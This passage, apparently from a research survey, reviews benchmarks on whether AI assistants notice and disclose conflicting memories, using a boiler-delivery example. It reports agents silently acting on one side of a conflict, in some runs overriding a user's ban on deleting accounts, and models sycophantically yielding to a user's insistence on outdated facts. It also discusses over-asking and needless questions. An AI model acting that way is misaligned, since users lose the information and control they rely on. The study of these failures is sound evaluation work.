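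Doubtful items can't account for most of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92% of the direct questions about same-matter conflicts, so it accepted that nearly all of those beliefs might be out of date. It still went along with most of the false presuppositions about them. The scores on propagated conflicts are less certain because those scenarios depend more on guesses about the user's life.

### Results from newer models

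Few results on the full histories are available for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dates from February 2026. In September 2026, *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) still cited 55.2% as the best score of any model. *TRACE* (2026), also from that month, reports about 90% for a memory system running on a Gemini model, on two of three groups of propagated conflicts. A simpler method tested for comparison scored 78% and 70% on the same groups, far above the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on propagated conflicts in the original study. The set-up in *TRACE* was therefore probably easier, and the 90% isn't comparable with the earlier scores.

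Sun and He (2026) report the most detailed newer results in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% when they gave it about 5,700 tokens of excerpts from each history instead of the full 150,000. This doesn't show that it is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the excerpts included both the old and the new message for only 58% of the questions. For many of the others, the model couldn't have known about the conflict.

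Sun and He then added a step that checks the model's draft reply before the user sees it. The obvious method is to list what the draft assumes about the user and look for anything out of date. Using this method, GPT-5.5 found the outdated assumption in 88% of drafts for direct questions and all drafts for false presuppositions, but in only 38% of drafts for ordinary requests. The rate for ordinary requests was low because a reply can depend on an old fact without stating it. For example, a list of weekend activities in Seattle doesn't mention that the user lives there, and a household's to-do list might include "be at home on the 9th" without mentioning the delivery.

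Their system therefore also works in the other direction. It draws up a timeline of what has changed in the user's life and asks, for each change, whether the draft still fits. Before it rewrites a reply on the basis of a proposed change, a program checks that the quotations behind it really appear in the history and that the new one is later than the old. The program can't check whether the new fact really replaces the old one, which is the difficulty in the scorpion case. The table shows the share of replies that passed, in percent:

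| Probe | Same matter: draft | Same matter: checked | Propagated: draft | Propagated: checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 61.5 | 80 | 29 | 63 |
| False presupposition | 21.5 | 80.5 | 12.5 | 62 |
| Ordinary request | 63.5 | 80.5 | 49 | 75.5 |

The overall score rose to 73.6%. As with CUPMem, the largest gains were on false presuppositions, but this system also did well on ordinary requests, where CUPMem was weak. This suggests that checking the reply as well as the stored notes helps. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, written by a Claude model, the checking did not significantly improve the score.

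Unlike the original study, this one also tested cases with no conflict. The full system rewrote 80% of the replies in these cases, mostly by adding a question to confirm that a fact about the user was still true. LLM judges rated more than half of these questions unnecessary. A restricted version, which intervenes only when it finds a definite change, rewrote 3% of the conflict-free replies and still scored 72.3% on *STALE*. It therefore kept nearly all the benefit without the extra questions.

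## Whether the system says that there is a conflict

An assistant can revise its conclusions correctly without telling the user about the conflict, so a test has to score revision and disclosure separately.

### What counts as a flag

A flag names both claims, states that they can't both be true (or can't both be followed), and reaches the user while there is still time to act on it. Suppose the user has mentioned the nine-day delivery and then asks for a plan for the week. Some possible replies are:

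| Reply | Type | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You told me earlier that delivery takes five days, and now it's nine. Both can't be right. With nine days the boiler arrives on 12 March, after the installer's visit. Shall I move the visit?" | Flag | Meets all the conditions |
| "Delivery times can vary, so please check with the supplier." | Hedge | Names neither claim |
| "The installer comes on 13 March." | Silent | Uses the new figure without mentioning the old one |
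| "The installer comes on 9 March." | Silent | Uses the old figure without mentioning the new one |

A reply still counts as silent if the assistant notes the contradiction only in reasoning that the user never sees. The assistant can flag the contradiction by asking a clarifying question, or by moving the visit and explaining why. The false-presupposition probe in *STALE* is looser than this definition, because a reply can pass just by mentioning the user's new situation.

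How strictly disclosure is defined can greatly change the results. Lee and colleagues gave models two opposing characters to play. In ordinary tasks, 7% of replies stated that the two sets of demands couldn't both be met, 43% mentioned some tension between them, and 50% did neither. The disclosure rate is 7% or 50%, depending on whether mentioning tension counts. Even when the researchers asked directly whether the characters were compatible, only 33% of replies said they weren't. Not declaring a conflict is sometimes reasonable, because a person can often be both helpful and cautious, whereas a single delivery can't take both five days and nine.

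A reply can also favour one side while appearing balanced. Of the replies that the LLM judge classified as compromises, 35% leaned towards one of the two characters.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a test has 100 cases with a conflict and 100 no-conflict controls. System A flags 80 of the conflict cases and 60 of the controls, while System B flags 50 and 5. The table adds a system that flags everything:

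| Measure | System A | System B | Flags everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate (share of conflict cases flagged) | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate (share of controls flagged) | 60% | 5% | 100% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 80/140 = 57% | 50/55 = 91% | 100/200 = 50% |
| F1 | 67% | 65% | 67% |

Without the controls, System A would look much better than System B, and the system that flags everything would look perfect. The controls show that System A is only somewhat more likely to flag a case with a conflict than one without, while System B is ten times as likely.

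F1 is a common way to combine precision (P) and the hit rate (H), calculated as 2PH/(P + H). It hides the difference here, since System A ties with the system that flags everything and both score slightly higher than System B. When half the cases contain a conflict, a system can get an F1 score of 67% just by flagging every case.

Precision also depends on how common conflicts are. Suppose the same two systems handle 2,000 real conversations, of which 100 contain a conflict. System A gives 80 correct warnings and 1,140 needless ones, so its precision falls from 57% to under 7%. System B gives 50 correct warnings and 95 needless ones, for a precision of 34%. A household that gets 14 needless warnings for every useful one will probably stop reading them. The hit and false-alarm rates don't depend on how common conflicts are, so they are better for comparing tests.

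The controls also have to be hard enough. If the control for the nine-day notice is a message about the weather, a system can pass by flagging every message that contains a second delivery time. A better control is a message that a different item, such as a radiator, will take nine days to arrive.

### Models that notice a conflict but don't mention it

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models detect a conflict and whether they report it to the user. The researchers took 100 detailed writing instructions and added requirements that contradicted earlier ones. One instruction, for example, asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. They then asked models whether each instruction contained a conflict, using the original instructions as controls. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 85% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87%. Always answering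 "yes" would have scored about 67%.

The models reported conflicts much less often when they only had to carry out the instruction. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which told the user most often, did so in 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict itself, with an explanation, in 9%. Both models have since been replaced, but their results show that a good detection score is a poor guide to whether a model will tell the user about a conflict.

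Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found a similar gap in agents, which are systems that let a language model use tools such as web search over many steps. The researchers study "epistemic humility", the willingness to recognise, act on and communicate uncertainty, and they score it in three parts:

- **Identify.** The agent recognises a specific conflict or gap in its knowledge while it is working. The score is an F1 over conflict cases and controls.
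- **Solve.** After recognising the problem, the agent makes a new tool call, such as another search, and finishes without repeating itself or running out of steps.
- **Escalate.** The agent's final message tells the user about the remaining uncertainty. The score is the share of wrong answers to conflict cases that do this.

Some cases pair a question with two passages that contradict each other. The matched control has the same question and two passages that agree. The other cases are long research tasks on which the model starts out confident of a wrong answer. Their controls use different questions, so a difference between these cases and their controls may come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the conflict.

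On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the agent Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% for Identify. It answered about 45% of the conflict questions wrongly and never acknowledged the uncertainty in those answers. Across all agents and datasets, higher accuracy tended to go with less escalation.

The judge's instructions for Escalate are close to the definition of a flag. The final message has to name a specific alternative answer or say what the evidence disagrees about, and "please verify" doesn't count. But these judgments are hard to make consistently. On 50 final answers, three people agreed 85% of the time, and the judge matched their majority verdict 72% of the time.

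The scores can also mislead. Identify covers only the steps before the final message, so an agent that answers immediately gets no credit for noticing a conflict, even if it mentions the conflict in its answer. This may explain why one agent, Nemotron-ToolOrchestra, scored 4% for Identify and 68% for Escalate on the questions with contradictory passages. Escalate leaves out the controls, so an agent that listed two possible answers to every question would score 100%.

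Without a false-alarm rate, the researchers' attempted remedy is hard to interpret. They added a prompt that asked agents to name unresolved conflicts and report any remaining uncertainty. On one dataset, this raised the Escalate score of an agent running on GPT-5 from 2% to 61%, while its accuracy fell from 30% to 23%. The prompt clearly made the agent express more uncertainty, but it may have done so even where there was no conflict, which the score wouldn't show.

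### How conflicts disappear between agents

The tests with contradictory passages or instructions give the model both claims from the start. In practice, an agent often has to find the claims first, and several agents may share the work. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens to the two claims during this process.

The researchers used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, in which agents review a company's documents and write a report on warning signs. They took numbers that appear in several documents and changed them in some of the folders. For example, a company's annual revenue might differ between the accounts and a presentation. This created 73 conflicts, five to seven per task. The agents received the usual task instructions but no list of the conflicts. An LLM judge counted a conflict as detected if the report explicitly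 flagged the discrepancy and compared the two figures accurately.

The study compares three ways of organising the work:

- **None.** One agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- **Optional.** A lead agent may read documents itself and may also create workers to help.
- **Required.** Workers each read an assigned part of the documents and report to the lead, which can't read the documents itself.

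The researchers ran each arrangement twice with each of three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, at similar cost. This gave 438 observations per arrangement (73 × 3 × 2).

To find where the evidence went missing, they measured pair recall at each stage. If Gᵢ = {Aᵢ, Bᵢ} is the pair of conflicting values in observation i, and Eᵢᵗ is the set of those values present at stage t, then

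Rᵗ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Gᵢ ⊆ Eᵢᵗ],

where N is the number of observations and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A stage gets no credit for having only one of the two values, because one value alone can't reveal a contradiction. The values may be spread over several agents, so two workers who have read one each count as having both.

The results, in percent, were:

| Stage | None | Optional | Required |
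| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents read both values | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Workers report both values | – | 12.8 | 24.4 |
| The lead has both values | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| The final report contains both values | 18.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| The final report flags the conflict | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

Systems that were required to delegate found more of the evidence but flagged fewer conflicts. Most of the loss occurred when workers reported to the lead. In 301 cases, the workers had together read both conflicting values, but their reports included both in only 106 (35%). A worker who sees only one revenue figure has no reason to question it and may leave it out of an otherwise accurate summary. At least one value was missing from the reports 73% of the time when different workers had read the two values, compared with about 50% when the same worker had read both.

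The single agent often dropped conflicts later, after it had read both values. It read both values in half of the conflicts, but its final report included both in fewer than one in five.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two arrangements on the same conflicts. When one worker had read both values, the system flagged the conflict 34% of the time with required delegation, compared with 23% for the single agent. When the values were split between workers, it flagged the conflict 10% of the time with required delegation, compared with 19% for the single agent. So delegation seems to help when one worker reads both values and to hurt when the values are split. However, the groups depend on what the workers happened to read, and the conflicts in one group may have been easier to find.

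The overall fall from 16.2% to 13.2% is weak evidence that required delegation reduces detection. It amounts to 13 fewer flags out of 438, in only 11 tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5 improved slightly, from 15.8% to 17.8%. The loss between workers and lead is much larger and occurred with all three models. But the experiment can't separate the effect of delegating from that of barring the lead from the documents. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the agents flagged discrepancies that didn't exist, so the detection rate under Optional might be higher partly because the agents flagged more readily.

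The same loss could happen with the boiler. If one worker reads the household's old messages and another reads the new ones, both may report that the boiler is on order and leave out the delivery time, so the lead would see no conflict to flag. Requiring workers to pass on every date and figure might prevent this, but the study didn't test it.

### When the reply is only an action

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* examines silent resolution, in which an agent chooses one side of a conflict and acts on it without telling the user. In each of its 52 scenarios, an agent's memory of the user conflicts with a written procedure from the developer. In one, the memory lists an old server address for deploying the user's software, the procedure requires a new address, and the user asks the agent to start the deployment. The basic version of the test doesn't rank either source above the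 other, so the test records which source the agent follows and whether it mentions the conflict.

The test covered three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, in 1,383 runs. The agents disclosed nothing in 89% of the runs. They named the conflict or justified their choice in 5%, and stopped to ask in 6%.

The test probably understates how often these agents would tell users about a conflict in actual use. In 887 runs the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, for example to deploy the software, and 98.8% of those calls came with no text. The paper treats this as silence, but an assistant would normally act first and then tell the user what it had done. Because the test scores the reply that contains the tool call, it can miss a disclosure that would have come in the next message.

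The format doesn't explain all of the silence, since 70% of the 506 replies that contained text didn't mention the conflict either. But many of these replies probably came from the 13 scenarios about format, such as whether to confirm a finished backup in one sentence or in a report of at least 300 words, and few users would want to hear about that conflict. The test also detects disclosure with a list of key phrases, so it misses disclosures worded differently. The 89% is therefore best read as an upper limit for these three models.

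*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a much larger study with the same limitations, tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions and collected almost 1.9 million replies. When a model followed one of two conflicting instructions, it flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies, again judged by key phrases. That figure excludes replies in which the model asked a question instead of acting. The two gpt-oss models took no action in about a fifth of their replies, but mostly because they were requesting missing content, so counting those replies would probably add few real flags.

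The results from He and colleagues are better evidence that format isn't the only cause of the problem. In their test the model writes free text and could easily mention the conflict, yet GPT-4o almost never did. For agents that use tools, a fairer test would let the run continue until the agent writes a closing message, then check whether that message mentions the conflict. If the action can't be undone, the warning has to come before the tool call to be useful.

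### Giving way when the user insists

An assistant can flag a conflict correctly and then drop the point when the user pushes back. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, observed this in conversations between agents and a simulated user. The benchmark has 238 tasks, and an agent passes only if it explicitly detects the conflict and doesn't disclose or change protected information. The conflicts are of three kinds:

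- **A false premise.** The user wants the import tariff on sushi and says that sushi comes from Korea.
- **A mismatched identity.** The user's email address matches a customer record, but the name doesn't.
- **An outdated record.** The user asks the agent to use a contact detail that another record shows is no longer valid.

In one task of the third kind, the database contained a current phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models correctly worked out that the old number had expired, but models including GPT-5.1 then used it when the simulated user kept insisting on it. Lyu and colleagues call this "temporal sycophancy" but don't say how often it happened, so their example shows only that such reversals occur. Pal and colleagues' experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up most of its correct answers when challenged, suggests that they can be common.

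Results were similar for the false premises, where the best model passed only seven of 27 tasks about the birthplaces of historical figures. Agents began to reason correctly only when the simulated user sounded less sure of the wrong answer, which suggests the agents had the right information but deferred to the user's confidence.

No model was reliable on all three kinds of conflict. Gemini 3 Flash passed 80% of the tasks with outdated records but only 7% of those with false premises. Every task contains a conflict, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent challenges a user who is right.

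A user's insistence can be a good reason for the assistant to change what it does but not what it believes. If the household tells the assistant to keep the installer on 9 March anyway, the assistant can leave the booking alone, since the decision is theirs. But it should still expect the boiler on the 12th and say so. If the user instead says that they have just phoned the supplier and delivery takes five days after all, that is new evidence, and the assistant should revise that belief. A test of insistence therefore has to have the user repeat the claim without adding evidence for it.

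### Conflicts that don't need a flag

Some conflicts are too trivial to mention. If one email gives the boiler's weight as 38 kg and another gives 38.4 kg, nothing in the household's plans depends on which is right. Flagging the conflict would be correct by the definition but would waste the reader's time.

In other cases the user has already settled the conflict. If they write "delivery takes nine days, not the five I told you", the assistant doesn't need to tell them that the two figures disagree. It should still tell them that the installer's visit has to move, because they may not have thought of that.

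A rule can also settle a conflict in advance. In some runs, *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* added an instruction that the written procedure always takes precedence over the user's memory. GPT-OSS-20B, the only model that often stopped to ask, did so in 11 of 53 written replies with this rule, compared with 31 of 79 without it. Asking less often is reasonable when the answer is already known, but in some scenarios the procedure requires a drastic action, such as deleting accounts, that the user's memory forbids. In these permission conflicts, the rule raised the share of runs in which the model followed the procedure from 28% to 90%. Even if the rule settles which instruction to follow, the user would still want to know that the agent is about to override their ban.

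Stopping to ask is safe but can be frustrating, as the same paper notes. If the system instead acts and reports its choice, the user can correct it afterwards, which suits an installer's visit that the household can easily rebook. Under their instructions in *KC-Bench*, agents may skip clarification only if the evidence is sufficient and consistent, and they may never skip an identity check. Asking too many questions is a real risk, as Sun and He's full checking system showed by asking needless ones.

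An ordinary hit rate goes up even when the conflicts a system flags are trivial or already settled. The test maker can avoid this by putting those conflicts in a third group, separate from the important conflicts and the controls, and reporting how often the system flags them. A conflict is important if it changes a conclusion the user relies on in a way the user doesn't already know about. The nine-day notice is important because it moves the arrival and the installer's visit, but the boiler's weight changes nothing and belongs in the third group.

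## Conflicts that the evidence cannot settle

The case of the nine-day notice has a right answer because the supplier sent the notice to replace its own earlier figure. Suppose instead that the household has an email from the supplier giving five days and a note of a phone call in which the courier said nine, with nothing to show which is better informed. The boiler could arrive on 8 March or 12 March, and the assistant can't tell which from these records, so a test that accepted only one date would reward a lucky guess.

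Memory benchmarks usually avoid such cases. In *MemConflict* (2026), for example, questions about conflicts keep a gold answer, which for a changed fact is its latest valid value. TANGLE, the benchmark that *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* introduced in August 2026, consists entirely of cases without a single right answer. Its 541 cases concern 40 invented people. In each one, an assistant has notes about a person, who asks for help with something ordinary but leaves out the information that would settle the conflict. The cases are of three kinds:

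- **The deciding context is missing** (193 cases). Greg, a firefighter, drinks moderately if he is off the next day and abstains if he has to work. He asks how to handle drinking around his duty roster, without mentioning whether he works tomorrow.
- **The behaviour keeps changing** (121 cases). Ethan, a retired accountant, logged every expense for three weeks, then just checked his bank balance once a week. He has since gone back to detailed logging twice, giving up after two weeks and then after ten days. He asks for a budgeting system that he can maintain.
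- **The sources disagree** (227 cases). Two bank employees have told Amina, a shop owner, that she has a business account, but her accountant's printed summary lists it as personal. She asks for help confirming which it is.

Greg's notes can all be true. They conflict only as advice for tonight, because he can't both drink and abstain. The day of the week doesn't resolve the conflict. He usually drinks only on Fridays and Saturdays, but he drank on a Wednesday when he had Thursday off, and refused on a Friday before an early equipment check. In Amina's case, the notes alone can't resolve the conflict, but a written statement from the bank would.

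### Lost information or poor reasoning

An assistant can mishandle Amina's question because it reasons badly about the two claims, or because its memory system lost one of them. To tell these apart, the researchers test every case in two ways. In the oracle track, the model receives all 8 to 11 notes, shuffled with six distracting ones on related matters. In the pipeline track, the same facts come up across about 65 conversations per person over 10 to 18 months, and a memory system has to extract them before the model can answer.

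The oracle track leaves nothing out, so a poor answer there points to the model's reasoning. For the pipeline track, the researchers check whether the notes that reach the model contain the whole conflict, part of it, or none of it. Letta kept the whole conflict 91.7% of the time, Mem0 69.1%, A-mem 47.0%, and MemOS 46.2%. When the whole conflict survived, the models noticed and explained it about equally well whichever system had supplied the notes, so most of the difference between the systems comes from what they lose. If a system keeps the accountant's summary but drops the bank employees' claims, the model can give Amina sensible-looking advice without any sign that someone disagrees.

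A note can go missing because the system never stored it or because it couldn't find it again. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SubtleMemory*, separate these causes by also giving the model everything the system stored from the relevant conversations, without a search. They start with the contradictions that GPT-5.4 handled correctly when it could read the original conversations. A-Mem had stored enough for a correct answer in 84% of these, and its search found enough in 72% of those. For the agent OpenClaw with its own memory, the figures were 71% and 34%, so it lost more in the search than in storage.

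Perfect memory wouldn't solve the whole problem. Even when given the original conversations, GPT-5.4 handled only 69% of the contradictions correctly, compared with 95% of the cases where it had to choose between similar but compatible memories.

### Grading without a gold answer

TANGLE grades how a model deals with the conflict instead of which side it picks. An LLM judge gives each reply 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions, for a maximum of 20, using slightly different criteria for each kind of conflict. Suppose the household asks when to book the installer, and the assistant replies: "The supplier's email gives five days, but the courier said nine on the phone. I'm going with five, so the boiler will arrive on 8 March. Book the installer for the 9th. Would you like a morning visit?" Under the criteria for disagreeing sources, this reply would get 10 points:

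| Dimension | What earns 4 points | This reply | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Matching each main source to its claim and showing the contradiction | 4 | It gives both sources and both figures |
| Diagnosing | Comparing the sources' credibility on several grounds | 1 | It picks a source without giving a reason |
| Calibrating confidence | Stating what is uncertain and what would settle it, with only low-risk advice until then | 0 | It treats a disputed date as certain |
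| Asking | A plan for checking the claims, with a decision for each outcome | 1 | Its question has nothing to do with the dispute |
| Staying faithful to memory | No invented facts, and every claim credited to the right source | 4 | All its facts about the delivery come from the notes |

A better reply would point out that the supplier's figure is in writing but the courier makes the delivery. It would suggest asking the courier to confirm the date, then booking the installer for 9 March if delivery takes five days or 13 March if it takes nine. Until the courier confirms, the household could ask the installer to hold the later date.

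For 62 of the source disagreements, mostly about medical care and authorisations, the judge also marks the reply as safe, partial or unsafe. This mark doesn't count towards the 20 points. In one case, a clinic's record rules out ibuprofen for a child, but her mother says the paediatrician recommended it and suspects the clinic mixed up two patients. Telling the mother to give ibuprofen would be marked unsafe, or partial if the reply included a meaningful warning to check first. Advising her to wait for confirmation would be marked safe.

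### Models notice the conflict but don't ask about it

The researchers tested five models (GPT-4o, GLM-4.7, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and had two LLM judges score every reply separately. Even with the complete notes, the best model averaged less than 15 points out of 20. The kind of conflict made a large difference to the average score:

| Kind of conflict | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 |
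| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing context | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Disagreeing sources | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Changing behaviour | 10.8 | 10.1 |

Every model scored lowest on asking. In the cases of changing behaviour, the models averaged about 3.5 points for faithfulness, but about 1 or less for calibration and under 0.7 for asking. They typically described the person's history accurately, then recommended a fixed plan that assumed the person would stick to it this time. Distracting notes made the replies slightly worse. On a subset of 60 cases, adding six distracting notes lowered the average total by 0.6 points according to one judge and 0.9 according to the other.

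The scores for asking probably understate how well the models handled missing context, because a reply without a question gets 0 even when no question is needed. An assistant could tell Greg that a drink or two is fine if he is off tomorrow, and that he should abstain if he isn't. Greg knows whether he is off, so the advice is complete. The reply could earn full marks for calibration but would still get 0 for asking.

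### Why fixed rules fail

A rule such as "the latest statement wins" gives the right answer for the nine-day notice, and it would also remove TANGLE's conflicts. The researchers tried this rule on the cases of changing behaviour. For Ethan, the latest method is detailed expense logging, which he has just abandoned for the third time, and the rule discards the history that makes another attempt doubtful.

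For the cases with missing context, they tried going with the majority of the notes. Counting Greg's notes may show how often he drinks, but not whether he works tomorrow. The count was also tied in 28% of these cases, and the margin was at most one note in 71.5%.

They tried a fixed ranking for disagreeing sources, but a rule that puts official records above personal reports would settle the ibuprofen case in favour of a record that may belong to another child. A program that decided when to be careful by looking for opposing words in the notes detected only 18% of the conflicts, because notes like Greg's rarely contradict each other openly.

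Rules that always pick a side were bound to do poorly under TANGLE's rubric, so a test with known answers is also useful. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, simulated 30 days in the lives of 480 people, four times over. Each person has a profile, a planner, daily self-reports, device data, and a log of details such as work hours and payments. These sources distort events in different ways. For example, people overstate their sleep, and the device data has gaps. A typical question is how many nights the person slept at least seven hours, with three possible answers.

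Taking the majority answer was right 69% of the time. Several biased sources can outvote an accurate one, so choosing the source that had been most reliable for that question in the training data did better, at 77%. A statistical method that learned how each source tends to err did best, at 80.3%. The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 70.0% with a prompt that described each source's typical bias, though it had no training examples. So a system can learn which sources to trust if someone can check their past claims against the truth. Amina's assistant has no such record for the bank or the accountant.

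### Answering fewer questions to make fewer mistakes

Yang and colleagues also let systems skip questions. The statistical method skips a question when its two most probable answers are too close in probability. Skipping raised its selective accuracy (the share of its answers that were right) from 80.3% to 85.3% but lowered its coverage (the share of questions it answered) from 100% to 78.3%.

Out of 1,000 questions, that means about 82 fewer wrong answers and 135 fewer right ones. If a skipped question does neither harm nor good, skipping is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer about a child's medicine does that much harm, but one about an installer's visit that the household can easily move may not. The tester can adjust the trade-off by changing how close the two answers must be before the method skips.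 An accuracy figure without the coverage is easy to misread, since a system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest questions.

The language models rarely skipped questions. GPT-5.4, when given the descriptions of bias, answered 95.4% of the questions and got 71.0% of those right, up from 69.7% when it had to answer everything. DeepSeek V3.2 never skipped. The format may explain part of this, because the models could only state whether they would skip and gave no confidence score on which the researchers could set a threshold. GPT-5.4 did identify some hard questions. In one run with three solved examples per question, it said it would skip only 2.6% of the questions. When it had to answer those, it got 46% right, compared with 75% overall.

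### Does the rubric favour caution?

One objection to TANGLE is that its rubric favors caution. The rubric gives points for expressing uncertainty and asking questions, and every case contains a conflict that the notes can't settle. A model therefore never loses points for raising unwarranted doubts.

The researchers partly concede this. They describe their comparison of fixed rules as "descriptive rather than a universal policy ranking", because the rubric rewards calibration and asking. In their own method, the model chooses an action before it writes: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a trial that is easy to undo. They instruct it to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more careful when a mistake would be more serious. With this method, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to verify in 74% of source disagreements and suggested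 a reversible trial in 68% of the cases of changing behaviour. Its calibration improved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score hardly changed.

This is a reasonable policy for an assistant, but it doesn't fix the scoring. To fix that, the benchmark would need cases in which a firm answer is right. Wang and colleagues include such cases, so they can measure how much caution reduces accuracy on them. On 141 questions from one user's history, they compared general guidance with explicit instructions to recognise conflicts and seek clarification where needed. With the explicit instructions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on contradictions rose from 8% to 33%, but its overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63% because it did worse on compatible memories. GPT-5.4 improved from 64% to 81% on contradictions and did no worse elsewhere, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend on the model.

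Another remedy is to penalise needless questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports how often a model asks at least one question after everything is clear. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give a model one point for working out what an ambiguous request means, then subtract points for the length of its output and for unhelpful questions. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, but their average scores were −4.2 and 0.66. K2-Think V2 averaged about four turns of questions, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1, and lost most of its points because of the length of its output. The right penalty depends on the stakes. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be better than a short conversation when a mistake could be serious, as it could for the child whose records disagree about ibuprofen.

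## Scoring what an explanation says

An assistant can flag the two delivery times correctly and still explain the conflict badly. A full explanation has five parts:

- **The two claims.** Delivery takes five days, or it takes nine.
- **The source and time of each claim.** The household gave the five-day figure in its first conversation, and the supplier's notice came later.
- **Why both can't hold.** A single delivery can't take both five days and nine.
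- **Which claim the assistant now relies on, and why.** It relies on nine days because the supplier has replaced its own figure.
- **What follows.** The boiler arrives on 12 March and the installer has to come on the 13th or later, but the old boiler still has to be off on the 9th.

If the evidence can't settle the conflict, the fourth part should say what would settle it. Here are three explanations that an assistant might give:

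- **Good:** "In our first conversation you told me that delivery takes five days. The supplier's notice today gives nine, and one delivery can't take both. I'm using nine because the supplier has corrected its own figure. The boiler should now arrive on 12 March, so the installer has to come on the 13th or later. The old boiler must still be off on the 9th for the gas inspection."
- **Fluent but wrong:** "I've spotted an important discrepancy! In our first conversation you mentioned five-day delivery, but the supplier's notice today gives nine days. Both can't be right, and I'm going with nine because the courier has confirmed it. Your boiler will arrive on 12 March, so I suggest moving the installer to the 13th. The good news is that you can keep the old boiler running on the 9th."
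- **Terse but right:** "The supplier now says nine days, not five. The boiler arrives on 12 March. Move the installer to the 13th or later. The old boiler must still be off on the 9th for the inspection."

The fluent explanation invents a confirmation from the courier and forgets the gas inspection. The table grades all three on eight yes-or-no criteria, with weights from 1 to 3 for importance:

| Criterion | Weight | Good | Fluent | Terse |
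| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States both delivery times | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the source and time of both | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| States that one delivery can't take both | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relies on nine days | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the right reason for that | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boiler arrives on 12 March | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installer comes on 13 March or later | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
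| Old boiler is off on 9 March for the inspection | 3 | Yes | Contradicts it | Yes |

The fluent and terse explanations both meet six criteria, so a simple count scores them equally. If a contradiction subtracts as many points as a correct statement adds, the fluent one drops to five. With both this penalty and the weights, the good explanation scores 17 out of 17, the terse one 15 and the fluent one 9.

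### Four grading methods

The oldest automatic method compares the explanation with a reference text, using measures such as BLEU and ROUGE that count shared words and phrases. Suppose the reference is "The boiler arrives on 12 March, so the installer must move." "The boiler arrives on 8 March, so the installer must stay" shares 9 of its 11 words with the reference, although it gets both facts wrong. "Expect delivery on the 12th and rebook the installer" is right but shares only 4 of its 9 words. Later measures compare meanings instead of words, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) notes that they too may miss factual errors.

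Another method is to ask a judge for one overall grade. The judge must then decide how much a missing source matters compared with a wrong date, and readers can't see that decision in the grade. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested broad grades for qualities such as correctness and coherence. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded them. People rated a sample of 60. The judge's scores roughly matched people's view of which models were better, but often differed from people's ratings on individual excerpts, especially where the speaker's meaning wasn't literal. The researchers recommend using such grades to screen out weak models, but not to replace human graders.

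Separate yes-or-no criteria show exactly what an explanation got wrong. *SLR-EVAL* (2026) uses them to grade AI agents that look for flaws in 58 software design proposals. Its 1,726 criteria come from experts' written reviews of the same proposals. Each criterion tests one thing, makes sense on its own, and specifies which near misses earn no credit. The judge may accept different wording but may not fill in what the answer leaves out. In the boiler example, the test maker would have to decide in advance whether "nine days, not five" counts as saying that both can't be true.

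Writing good criteria takes work. Language models drafted the criteria in *SLR-EVAL*, and researchers then changed or removed 24% of them. The weights make a large difference to the fluent explanation's score, but the ranking of the 23 agents hardly changed when the researchers gave every criterion the same weight (a rank correlation of 0.993).

A list of criteria also can't cover everything. *SLR-EVAL* neither rewards nor penalizes statements that match no criterion, because they may be valid points that the experts missed. It deducts marks only for contradictions. Under this rule, the fluent explanation gets no credit for a correct reason when it relies on the courier's invented confirmation, but it loses no other marks. TANGLE, the benchmark of conflicts that the evidence can't settle, detects inventions by having the judge list every factual claim about the user and look for each one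 in the notes.

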